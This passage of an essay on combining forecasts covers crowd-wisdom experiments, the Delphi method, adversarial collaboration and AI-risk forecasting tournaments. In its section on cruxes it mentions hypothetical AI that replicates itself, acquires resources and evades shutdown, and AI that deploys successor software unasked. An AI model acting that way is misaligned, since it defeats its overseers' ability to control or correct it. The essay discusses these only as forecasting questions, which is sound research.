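This confidence was partly justified, though Lorenz and colleagues describe it as a psychological trap. Page's identity implies that if the answers become less varied and their average is no more accurate, the individual answers must have improved. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed this. A student therefore had some reason to be more confident in her own answer, but the students' agreement gave an outsider no reason to be more confident in the group's answer.

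The experiment also shows that the choice of average can matter more than the exchange of answers. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. Switzerland had 198 murders, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* guesses together and takes the *n*th root, was 174, because it gives much less weight to huge guesses. Timelines often have a similar shape, with many dates in the next decade or two and a few much later, so a median or geometric mean of the waiting times often summarizes them better than an ordinary average.

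Becker's dissertation also includes an experiment with more encouraging results, which he published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and had them estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Most worked in networks of 40, where they saw their contacts' average answer and could revise their own twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

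In the equal networks, the typical individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's mean by 10%, and the error of its median by 12%. Groups whose members revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no such improvement. The equal networks improved because people whose first answers were accurate changed them less, which gave those answers more influence on everyone else.

In networks with a central person, the error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The central person didn't need to be especially accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, someone who says 120 pulls the mean in the right direction despite being further off than the group.

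Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect an improvement of this size. They did see the group's error fall slightly, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

In both, agreement grew much faster than accuracy. In Becker's equal networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43%. The mean began about 0.7 standard deviations from the truth and ended closer to it, but the remaining error was about 1.1 of the new, smaller standard deviations. Anyone who judged these groups' reliability by how closely they agreed would therefore have been more overconfident than before.

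### When people talk

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

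The participants then again answered all eight questions alone. On the questions they hadn't discussed, their second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so extra time to think can't explain much of the gain.

Discussion apparently removed some of the error that everyone shared, which averaging can't do. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the groups' accuracy with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, but none did as well. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. A group might, for instance, have worked out the tower's height by comparing it with a building one member knew.

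Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups. As a result, sampling from different groups improved accuracy. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

This design depends on groups that don't talk to one another. Forecasters who read the same blogs and comment on the same drafts are closer to one very large group, so even a good discussion among them gives an outsider only one group's answer.

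The Good Judgment Project, which took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, found that teams could also improve real forecasts. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that the teams were more accurate. Team members could share news and question one another's reasoning over months, and they received scores as outcomes became known. People who forecast automated AI research get no such scores on their main question, so their colleagues find it harder to learn whose arguments to trust.

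Brief chats between strangers helped much less. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) put 4,000 people in groups of 20. Half the groups chatted online for three minutes, while the rest saw only one another's numerical estimates and revised their own several times. The group's mean became more accurate in 54% of trials with chatting and 45% with exchanging estimates, neither clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

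The effect of chatting varied with the group's first answers. Chatting improved 69% of the groups in which most members' first answers were on the same side of the mean as the truth, but only 40% of those in which most were on the other side. Groups tended to move towards the members who talked most, who were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

Suppose five forecasters expect a milestone in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 years. Their mean is 5 years, and four of the five forecasts are below it. If one forecaster, chosen at random, dominates the conversation and pulls the mean slightly towards their own forecast, there is an 80% chance that it moves earlier. That shift makes the mean more accurate if the milestone is 3 years away, but less accurate if it is 8 years away. The forecasters can't tell in advance whether the shift will help, because that depends on the date they are trying to predict.

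Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues found a related pattern in four earlier experiments with 2,885 people, reported in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022). When a few first answers were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because the dominant person typically reduced the effect of the outliers. Without such outliers, groups did better when influence was equal. This qualifies the view in Centola's *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022) that groups improve most reliably when influence is less centralised. But the comparison was with an ordinary mean. Taking the median of the first answers would also limit the damage from outliers, without relying on whoever dominates.

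*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), an earlier model of the Zurich experiment, calls the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined", because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is initially.

The experiments' results make sense if discussion helps when better-informed people gain more influence. In Becker's equal networks, they gained influence because they stuck to their estimates. In the one-minute debates, people could probably recognise a good argument about the height of a tower. In the online chats, talkative people had more influence, but they knew little more than the others. Arguments about when AI research will be automated are much harder to check than arguments about a tower, so a persuasive speaker can more easily mislead people.

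### The Delphi method, step by step

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method to let experts learn from one another without a dominant speaker taking over. It grew out of military work. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, a 1951 RAND study used questionnaires to ask seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States irreparably. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described the procedure publicly, and it has changed little since:

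1. *Anonymous first answers.* Each panellist answers a questionnaire privately, and nobody learns who gave which answer. This is meant to stop famous or forceful people from dominating. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, wrote that there was very little correlation between how much people talk in groups and how much they know. Half a century later, Becker and colleagues put that correlation at 0.05 in their chat groups.
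2. *Controlled feedback.* The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and the range of the middle half, sometimes with anonymous reasons. This is meant to filter out what Dalkey called noise, the part of a discussion that serves people's own interests or the group's rather than the question.
3. *Revision.* Panellists privately answer again. They can change their minds without losing face, or refuse to change them without anyone staring at them, which is meant to reduce the pressure to conform.
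4. *Aggregation.* After the last round, the organisers combine the answers, often by taking the median. The panel doesn't have to agree, so nobody has to give in for the meeting to end, and one extreme answer can't move the result much.

The way organisers give feedback can bring back some of the pressure to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires, in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half of responses must defend or reconsider them. This can bring out information that only one person has. But people in the middle don't have to justify their answers, so a busy panellist can avoid extra work by moving towards the median.

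In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reports that answers usually converged strongly over the rounds, mostly between the first and second. Accuracy may also improve mostly in the early rounds. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions in pictures, and the median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange of answers but only to 9.8 after the second. Later rounds may therefore increase agreement without improving accuracy much.

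### How well Delphi works

Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968 on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave about 13,000 answers to around 350 factual questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made groups less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published. Sackman thought better-designed questionnaires should replace it, except perhaps for generating ideas informally.

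The psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright later reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than simple averages of separate people's answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

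The 12 to 2 count is fairly strong evidence that Delphi beats simple averages. If the two were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would come up only about 1% of the time. A result at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would come up about 22% of the time, so the case against ordinary discussion is much weaker than the ratio makes it look. Neither count shows how large the improvements were, and researchers may have been less likely to publish studies in which Delphi failed.

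The experiments also differ from real Delphi panels in ways that could matter. Many used students and general-knowledge questions, whereas RAND designed the method for experts who could explain their answers. When panellists see only numbers, Delphi is very similar to the number exchange that Becker and colleagues tested. That exchange improved accuracy in 61% of trials in their reanalysis of earlier data but only 45% in their new experiment. They could not explain the difference and thought it might be due to chance.

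The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed to combine Delphi's private answers with direct discussion. Each participant first researches the question and privately gives an estimate with a range. The group then looks at the anonymous answers and discusses why they differ, while a facilitator encourages people to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. Afterwards, everyone privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these without asking for a consensus.

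In a 2018 test by Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 76 people in eight groups used the protocol to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than the individuals' forecasts, and the second round improved both. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording. This could be especially useful for forecasts of automated AI research, where definitions differ widely. However, forecasters who agree on a definition may still share a mistaken view of how fast AI is improving.

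### A panel with eight friends on it

Twelve people on a hypothetical Delphi panel are forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. Eight of them belong to one cluster. They read the same forums, use the same measurements and have commented on one another's models. They privately forecast waits of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 years. The other four work in unrelated fields, have never met, and forecast 8, 10, 12 and 15 years.

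The organisers report a panel median of 4 years. Suppose that everyone then moves halfway from their own forecast to the median, and does so again after the next round:

| | Average of the eight | Average of the four | Panel median | Range of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3.3 years | 11.3 years | 4 years | 2 to 15 years |
| Round 2 | 3.6 years | 7.6 years | 4 years | 3 to 9.5 years |
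| Round 3 | 3.8 years | 5.8 years | 4 years | 3.5 to 6.8 years |

The gap between the two groups' averages shrinks from eight years to two. The median doesn't move, because there were enough people in the group of eight to determine it before the first round of feedback. An official report could truthfully state that twelve experts, answering anonymously, had converged on about 4 years. But the outsiders learned from the feedback only how many people held each view, which the organisers had determined by choosing whom to invite.

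If they had instead invited four people from the cluster, with forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, and eight outsiders, two forecasting 8 years, two 10, two 12 and two 15, the first median would have been 9 years. The same procedure would then have pulled the cluster towards the outsiders.

Real panellists wouldn't all move exactly halfway. Dalkey found that people changed their answers more the further they were from the median, as in this example, but that the change also depended on how far they were from the truth. The second tendency can protect a group if people who know little about a question realise it and defer more. It may be weaker for AI timelines, where even specialists can't be sure they know more than the others.

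Anonymity removes some pressure from this panel. The outsiders don't have to contradict a famous forecaster in public, and a junior member of the cluster can privately disagree with a senior one. But anonymity also hides that the eight know one another. In a meeting, the outsiders might notice that eight people kept citing the same report and give their agreement less weight. On the questionnaire, they look like eight separate experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, by the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

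Inviting more members of the cluster wouldn't correct a shared bias either. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a biased crowd move towards the most common answers and so agree more closely on a wrong one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites recent work in which small groups of biased people were more likely than large ones to reach the truth. To illustrate, if each person had only a 40% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, one person would be more likely to be right than the majority of a very large group, which would almost always be wrong.

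The table would look the same whether or not the eight are mistaken. They may have shorter timelines because they understand the evidence better, in which case the outsiders are right to move.

To learn whether outsiders change their forecasts out of deference or in response to reasons, the organisers could show some of them only the median and others only the arguments and data behind it. This would reveal little with four outsiders but could work well with a panel of several hundred. The organisers could also publish the first-round answers and a separate median for each group. If they asked panellists to list their main sources, readers could see how many panellists relied on the same report.

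### Who gets onto the panel

Dalkey wrote in 1969 that he expected two panels of equally competent people to give similar answers if organisers picked both at random from all the available experts. But he added that small advisory groups are probably never chosen that way. Organisers tend to start with people they know or have heard of, then ask them for more names. Recruiting this way for a panel on automated AI research would favour people who publish often and know other forecasters. Random selection would need a list of everyone qualified, and people disagree about whether an economist, a chip designer or a superforecaster belongs on it.

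Choosing AI researchers at random would stop the organisers' own contacts from being over-represented, but the researchers' forecasts still wouldn't be independent, since many of them read the same papers. A panel could also reserve places for people with different sources of evidence, at the risk of giving poorly informed views too much weight.

No Delphi study of AI timelines appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts from around the world three rounds of questions about 24 risks, including how likely and how severe the harms would be, which groups were most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. The study shows that a Delphi panel on AI can be large and international. But the questions didn't cover when AI research will be automated,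 and many of the answers will be hard to score because people can disagree about how severe a harm was even after it has happened.

The LEAP panel does ask about timelines and is large enough for the experiment with different kinds of feedback, but it isn't a Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute waited nine months before repeating its question about AI's impact. In a Delphi study, the rounds are usually close enough together that little outside news arrives between them, so a change of mind is more likely to come from the feedback. The institute could get the same advantage by asking panellists for a forecast, showing randomly chosen members different summaries of the others' answers, and asking again a week later.

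## What happens when forecasters who disagree work together?

In an adversarial collaboration, unlike on a Delphi panel, opponents know whom they disagree with and try to settle the dispute together. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out the method in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* Daniel Kahneman had shown that people often judge a politically active woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers instead asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. The two agreed in advance on experiments to test this, Barbara Mellers acted as a neutral arbiter, and all three published the results together.

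Agreeing on the test in advance makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away, but people still seldom admit defeat. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. But many came away with narrower claims about when each theory holds. All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample probably leaves out the worst experiences.

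Opponents' views can converge when they have good data. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), describe a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces also belong to a minority where they live. Language models listed the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. The study had no comparison project without AI, so it's unclear how much the models helped.

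Forecasters of AI can't run an experiment on the future. They can only argue, and agree on what later evidence would mean.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough attempt so far to have disagreeing forecasters work together was about AI catastrophe rather than automated research. In the 2022 XPT tournament, experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction from AI, and critics blamed shallow discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

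The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Many of them came through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from others in the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common.

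Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including essays by Karnofsky, and could question AI risk experts in three seminars. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent reading or seminars on sceptical arguments for the concerned group.

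The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to growing attention to AI among policymakers and the public rather than to the discussions.

It isn't obvious which group moved more. In percentage points, the concerned group closed a fifth of the gap and the sceptics almost none of it. If we instead count each doubling of the odds as an equal step, the concerned group closed about 5% of the gap and the sceptics about 3%. Some of this movement might have happened without discussion, because people chosen for extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again.

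Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could afterwards list most of the other's main arguments. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out this last point when they described the concerned group's case.

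The groups disagreed a good deal about timing. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly similar, at 40% and 30%, but the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100 and the sceptics put most of it later. When a question has a deadline, forecasts can differ by a factor of hundreds even if the forecasters mainly disagree about speed.

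### What would change their minds?

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. For the best of them, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the cruxes by their value of information, which is how much uncertainty a forecaster can expect to lose by learning the answer. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 bit for someone at 50%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the measure as

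value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*qH*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀)]

*p* is the forecaster's current probability of a catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the crux event happens. The forecaster would change *p* to *p*₁ if the event happened and to *p*₀ if it didn't.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning which happens will reduce her uncertainty about catastrophe from 0.722 bits to an average of 0.707 bits (0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627). That reduction of 0.015 bits is about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether a catastrophe will happen.

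When the organisers picked the best crux for each individual, the median value was still only about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. Shocking events often scored badly because forecasters thought them so unlikely. For example, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25% chance.

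A crux can be informative for two people without bringing them closer together. The question that promised to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For this question, the median pair of opponents were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
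|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a probability of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about 5% smaller than now. The gap would narrow in the more likely case, in which METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael worries less, but it would widen if METR did find them.

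Even this 5% depends on whose probabilities we use. The expected gap is 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but it stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%, because the possible increases and decreases in her forecast balance out, as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. In general, if two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect its answer to bring them closer in percentage points. Forecasters who want to settle a dispute should therefore look for events whose probability they disagree about.

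The crux closest to automated AI research was whether, by 2030, an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the sceptics' was 2%. Almost everyone would have taken such an event as a bad sign. But of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, this crux was the most promising for only seven, compared with 49 for METR's finding.

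These results assume that people know what would change their minds, and they may not. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the two deadly incidents occurred. When the organisers asked again and recommended spending an hour on the question, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants also often predicted that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet a few changed their estimates a lot during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

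AI might eventually help find better cruxes. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on a prediction market, then measured how far the market price moved when each crux resolved. The best models, from early 2026, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. More capable models did better, so the newest ones may have improved on this.

### When the crux is what one's peers think

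For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, would say they had halved their risk estimates. One of the five was Christiano, whom some forum users said they deferred to in 2022.

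If the alignment researchers became that much less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If superforecasters became more worried, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group's forecasts would change much less in proportion. The question about alignment researchers was expected to widen the gap the most, by about 10% for the median pair.

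Participants may simply defer to their peers, or they may think that if people they trust change their minds, something important must have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the second explanation more likely, which seems reasonable for a question that covers several years of news. But each group apparently trusted its own side to respond to good evidence and doubted that the other side would.

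Either way, a mistake by a few trusted researchers could mislead the whole group.

Organisers could try to separate the two explanations by first asking for a forecast on the assumption that METR had found the dangerous abilities. They could then ask again, adding that the participant's peers had seen the finding and hadn't changed their minds. If the forecast fell back towards its original value, the participant would be giving weight to peers beyond the evidence. That might still be sensible, since the peers might understand the finding better.

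### Finding where a disagreement lies

Conditional forecasts can show where two people disagree. Suppose Ines gives AI progress a 26% chance of tripling in speed and Jonas gives it 8.5%. They might agree that a tripling has a 40% chance if AI can do month-long research projects and a 5% chance if it can't. Ines must then think there is a 60% chance that AI can do such projects, and Jonas a 10% chance. Or they might both put that chance at 50% and agree on the 5%, but disagree about how likely a tripling is if AI can do the projects, with Ines saying 47% and Jonas 12%. Their overall forecasts are the same in both cases, but they should look for different evidence in each.

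METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in the 2025 pilot described earlier. The AI forecasters gave a median 20% chance of a tripling before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. On the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This looks like the case in which Ines and Jonas disagree about what AI will be able to do.

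The AI forecasters' median barely moved, however, from 20% to 20.5%. A single person who gave both forecasts would have to be almost certain that AI would reach this milestone, or think that it hardly mattered. Although reaching the milestone might bring the groups' forecasts closer together, missing it might push them further apart. If each group's medians were one person's forecasts, and the superforecaster gave the milestone a 25% chance, the superforecaster's forecast would fall from 8% to about 4.7% if AI missed it. The gap would then widen unless the AI forecaster had given the milestone a chance of more than about 87%.

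The pilot had eighteen participants, so it can only suggest where the disagreement lies. The medians before and after may come from different people. METR also warns that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, that some participants may have interpreted the definitions differently, and that its AI forecasters weren't representative of AI experts.

Some impressive results would do little to resolve the disagreement. In the pilot, both groups said they would learn hardly anything if AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected this by 2027.

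The AI forecasters and superforecasters agreed about automation but not about its consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The AI forecasters' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but this didn't close the gap.

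### Why new data may not settle it

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society for a day and a half. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works:

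- *Explosion.* AI does more and more of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and obstacles soon fall.
- *Fizzle.* AI does more and more of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- *Amdahl's law.* Some tasks resist automation and limit the speed of the whole process. (The name comes from a rule about computer performance.)
- *Expanding pie.* People keep finding new kinds of useful work that AI can't yet do.

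Forecasters who expect an explosion and those who expect a lasting bottleneck are hard to tell apart because both could predict the same speed-up. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the other 20%, research goes five times as fast. The two groups disagree about what happens to that 20%, and they would learn little about it from seeing the fivefold speed-up.

Toner and colleagues found that each cluster could explain away evidence that didn't fit its view. If AI is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software that someone will soon fix. If AI automates many research tasks, a sceptic can reply that those were the tasks that were easy to define and check. The argument over Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026 followed the same pattern, since nostalgebraist accepted that it had happened but disputed its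 cause.

The pilot is a little more encouraging because the superforecasters expected to respond to AI that could do month-long projects. Evidence so close to full automation may be harder to dismiss, but it may also come late. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data on AI's ability to set research directions until shortly before full automation.

Participants nevertheless agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, and that better measurements would help. For example, if researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that would support the expanding-pie view. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write the paper, so its conclusions aren't independent of that circle. But it adapts diagrams by Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", an essay predicting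 much slower change.

A workshop like this would be a full adversarial collaboration only if the two clusters also wrote down, before the data arrived, which results would count against their views and by how much.

### Group loyalty or different starting points?

People may have been defending their group's position in the 2023 result. If so, more discussion won't help much, and each group's internal agreement deserves less trust. Or they may have honestly started with different priors, the probabilities people hold before they see the evidence.

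A theorem by Robert Aumann would favour the first reading if the forecasters had identical priors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people with identical priors can't disagree if each one's probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them, but it calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. People with different priors can keep disagreeing after they have shared everything they know. A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% gives it odds of 1 to 3, and one who puts it at 0.1% gives it odds of 1 to 999. Evidence that doubles both forecasters' odds moves them to 40% and 0.2%, and the first forecaster's odds are still 333 times the second's. Eight weeks of discussion could hardly have produced evidence strong enough to close such a gap.

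A thoughtful opponent's opinion is also evidence, though, and the sceptics seem to have given it almost no weight. If the median sceptic had given even 5% weight to the concerned group's 25% forecast, the result would have been about 1.3%, more than ten times the sceptics' final median.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary blamed the concerned group, reasoning that if a long argument doesn't persuade people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't strong enough. The reader also suspected bias, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%. The worry is reasonable, but having a motive for bias doesn't prove that anyone was biased, and superforecasters may also be attached to the cautious methods that earned them their title. Another reader pointed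 out that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, since the historical record can't support them directly.

Other evidence points to a difference in general outlook. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that XPT participants who worried more about AI also gave higher chances to seemingly unrelated catastrophes. A more pessimistic outlook would explain this, whereas loyalty to a position on AI would not. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast, also traces the disagreement mainly to different forecasts and causal beliefs rather than moral conflict. It covers only reasons speakers gave in public, so it can't rule out social motives.

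People also change their minds only a little in disputes outside AI. Isch and colleagues questioned scientists who had run experiments that both sides helped to design, and found that the scientists rarely abandoned their theories.

On balance, different starting points seem to explain the result better than loyalty does. Both groups named events that would change their minds, and they agreed about much of the long-term future. But people who spend years in the same community may sincerely come to share its sense of which futures are plausible and which arguments to trust. If that shared starting point is wrong, their errors will be correlated even if nobody is copying a forecast or defending the group.

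When the cruxes resolve, the participants' conditional forecasts will allow a partial test of whether they honestly held different priors or were defending their group. People with different priors should change their estimates roughly as they said they would, whichever side the result favours, while people defending their group would tend to move less than they had said when the result favoured their opponents. Other news will also affect their estimates, and the change from 37% to 17% shows how unstable conditional forecasts can be. Most of the 2023 cruxes have a deadline of 2030, but forecasters of automated AI research could write down their own cruxes now and might get results sooner.

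## How can a set of timelines be corrected for shared information?

Anyone who needs a timeline before such cruxes resolve has to use forecasts that share an unknown amount of information. Organisers can reduce this overlap when they collect forecasts. Readers can also adjust for it when they combine forecasts, but this takes more guesswork.

### Collecting forecasts before people compare notes

Organisers can ask each forecaster for an independent impression before any discussion and an all-things-considered forecast afterwards. The Estimize experiments by Da and Huang are good evidence that collecting independent forecasts makes the group's average more accurate. Organisers can also ask forecasters which sources mattered most, whose judgement they deferred to, and how much they deferred.

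If forecasters say how much weight they gave to other people's forecasts, readers can calculate what each forecaster's own view was. Suppose Ann forecasts 4 years, and Ben forecasts 7 and says he gave half the weight to Ann's number. His own view must have been 10 years, because 7 is halfway between 4 and 10. Their own views average 7 years, while their published forecasts average 5.5. The correction is only as accurate as Ben's estimate of the weight he gave Ann's number. If he really gave it a third of the weight, his own view was 8.5 years.

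Recruiting outsiders can help even if they are much less accurate. Suppose a cluster has eight equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. An outsider with independent errors, given a suitably small weight, would improve the combined forecast more than a ninth member would, even if the outsider's typical error were eight times as large. But someone whose only source is the cluster's blog posts would not have independent errors.

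Combining forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined many teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds that the combined forecast had 34% less error than a simple baseline, while the best single model had 33% less. If the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the combined forecast would have had 97% less.

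One forecaster can also add a little variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's, though the repeated estimates helped more when the person started again from a different premise. For example, a forecaster who usually extrapolates benchmarks could base a second forecast on the history of automation in other industries.

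### Weighting clusters instead of people

Suppose a reader finds twelve timelines. Eight forecasters in one cluster predict 2 years, three in another predict 6, and one unconnected forecaster predicts 15. The formula for the effective number of forecasters gives a cluster of *n* people a total weight of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). These weights are best if everyone is equally accurate, every pair within a cluster has the same error correlation *r*, and errors are independent between clusters.

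With *r* at 0.6, the eight together get a weight of 1.54, the three together get 1.36, and the lone forecaster gets 1. The table uses geometric means so that one very late date doesn't dominate.

| Assumption | Share of the eight | Share of the three | Share of the one | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 (equal weight per person) | 67% | 25% | 8% | 3.1 years |
| *r* = 0.6 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 4.9 years |
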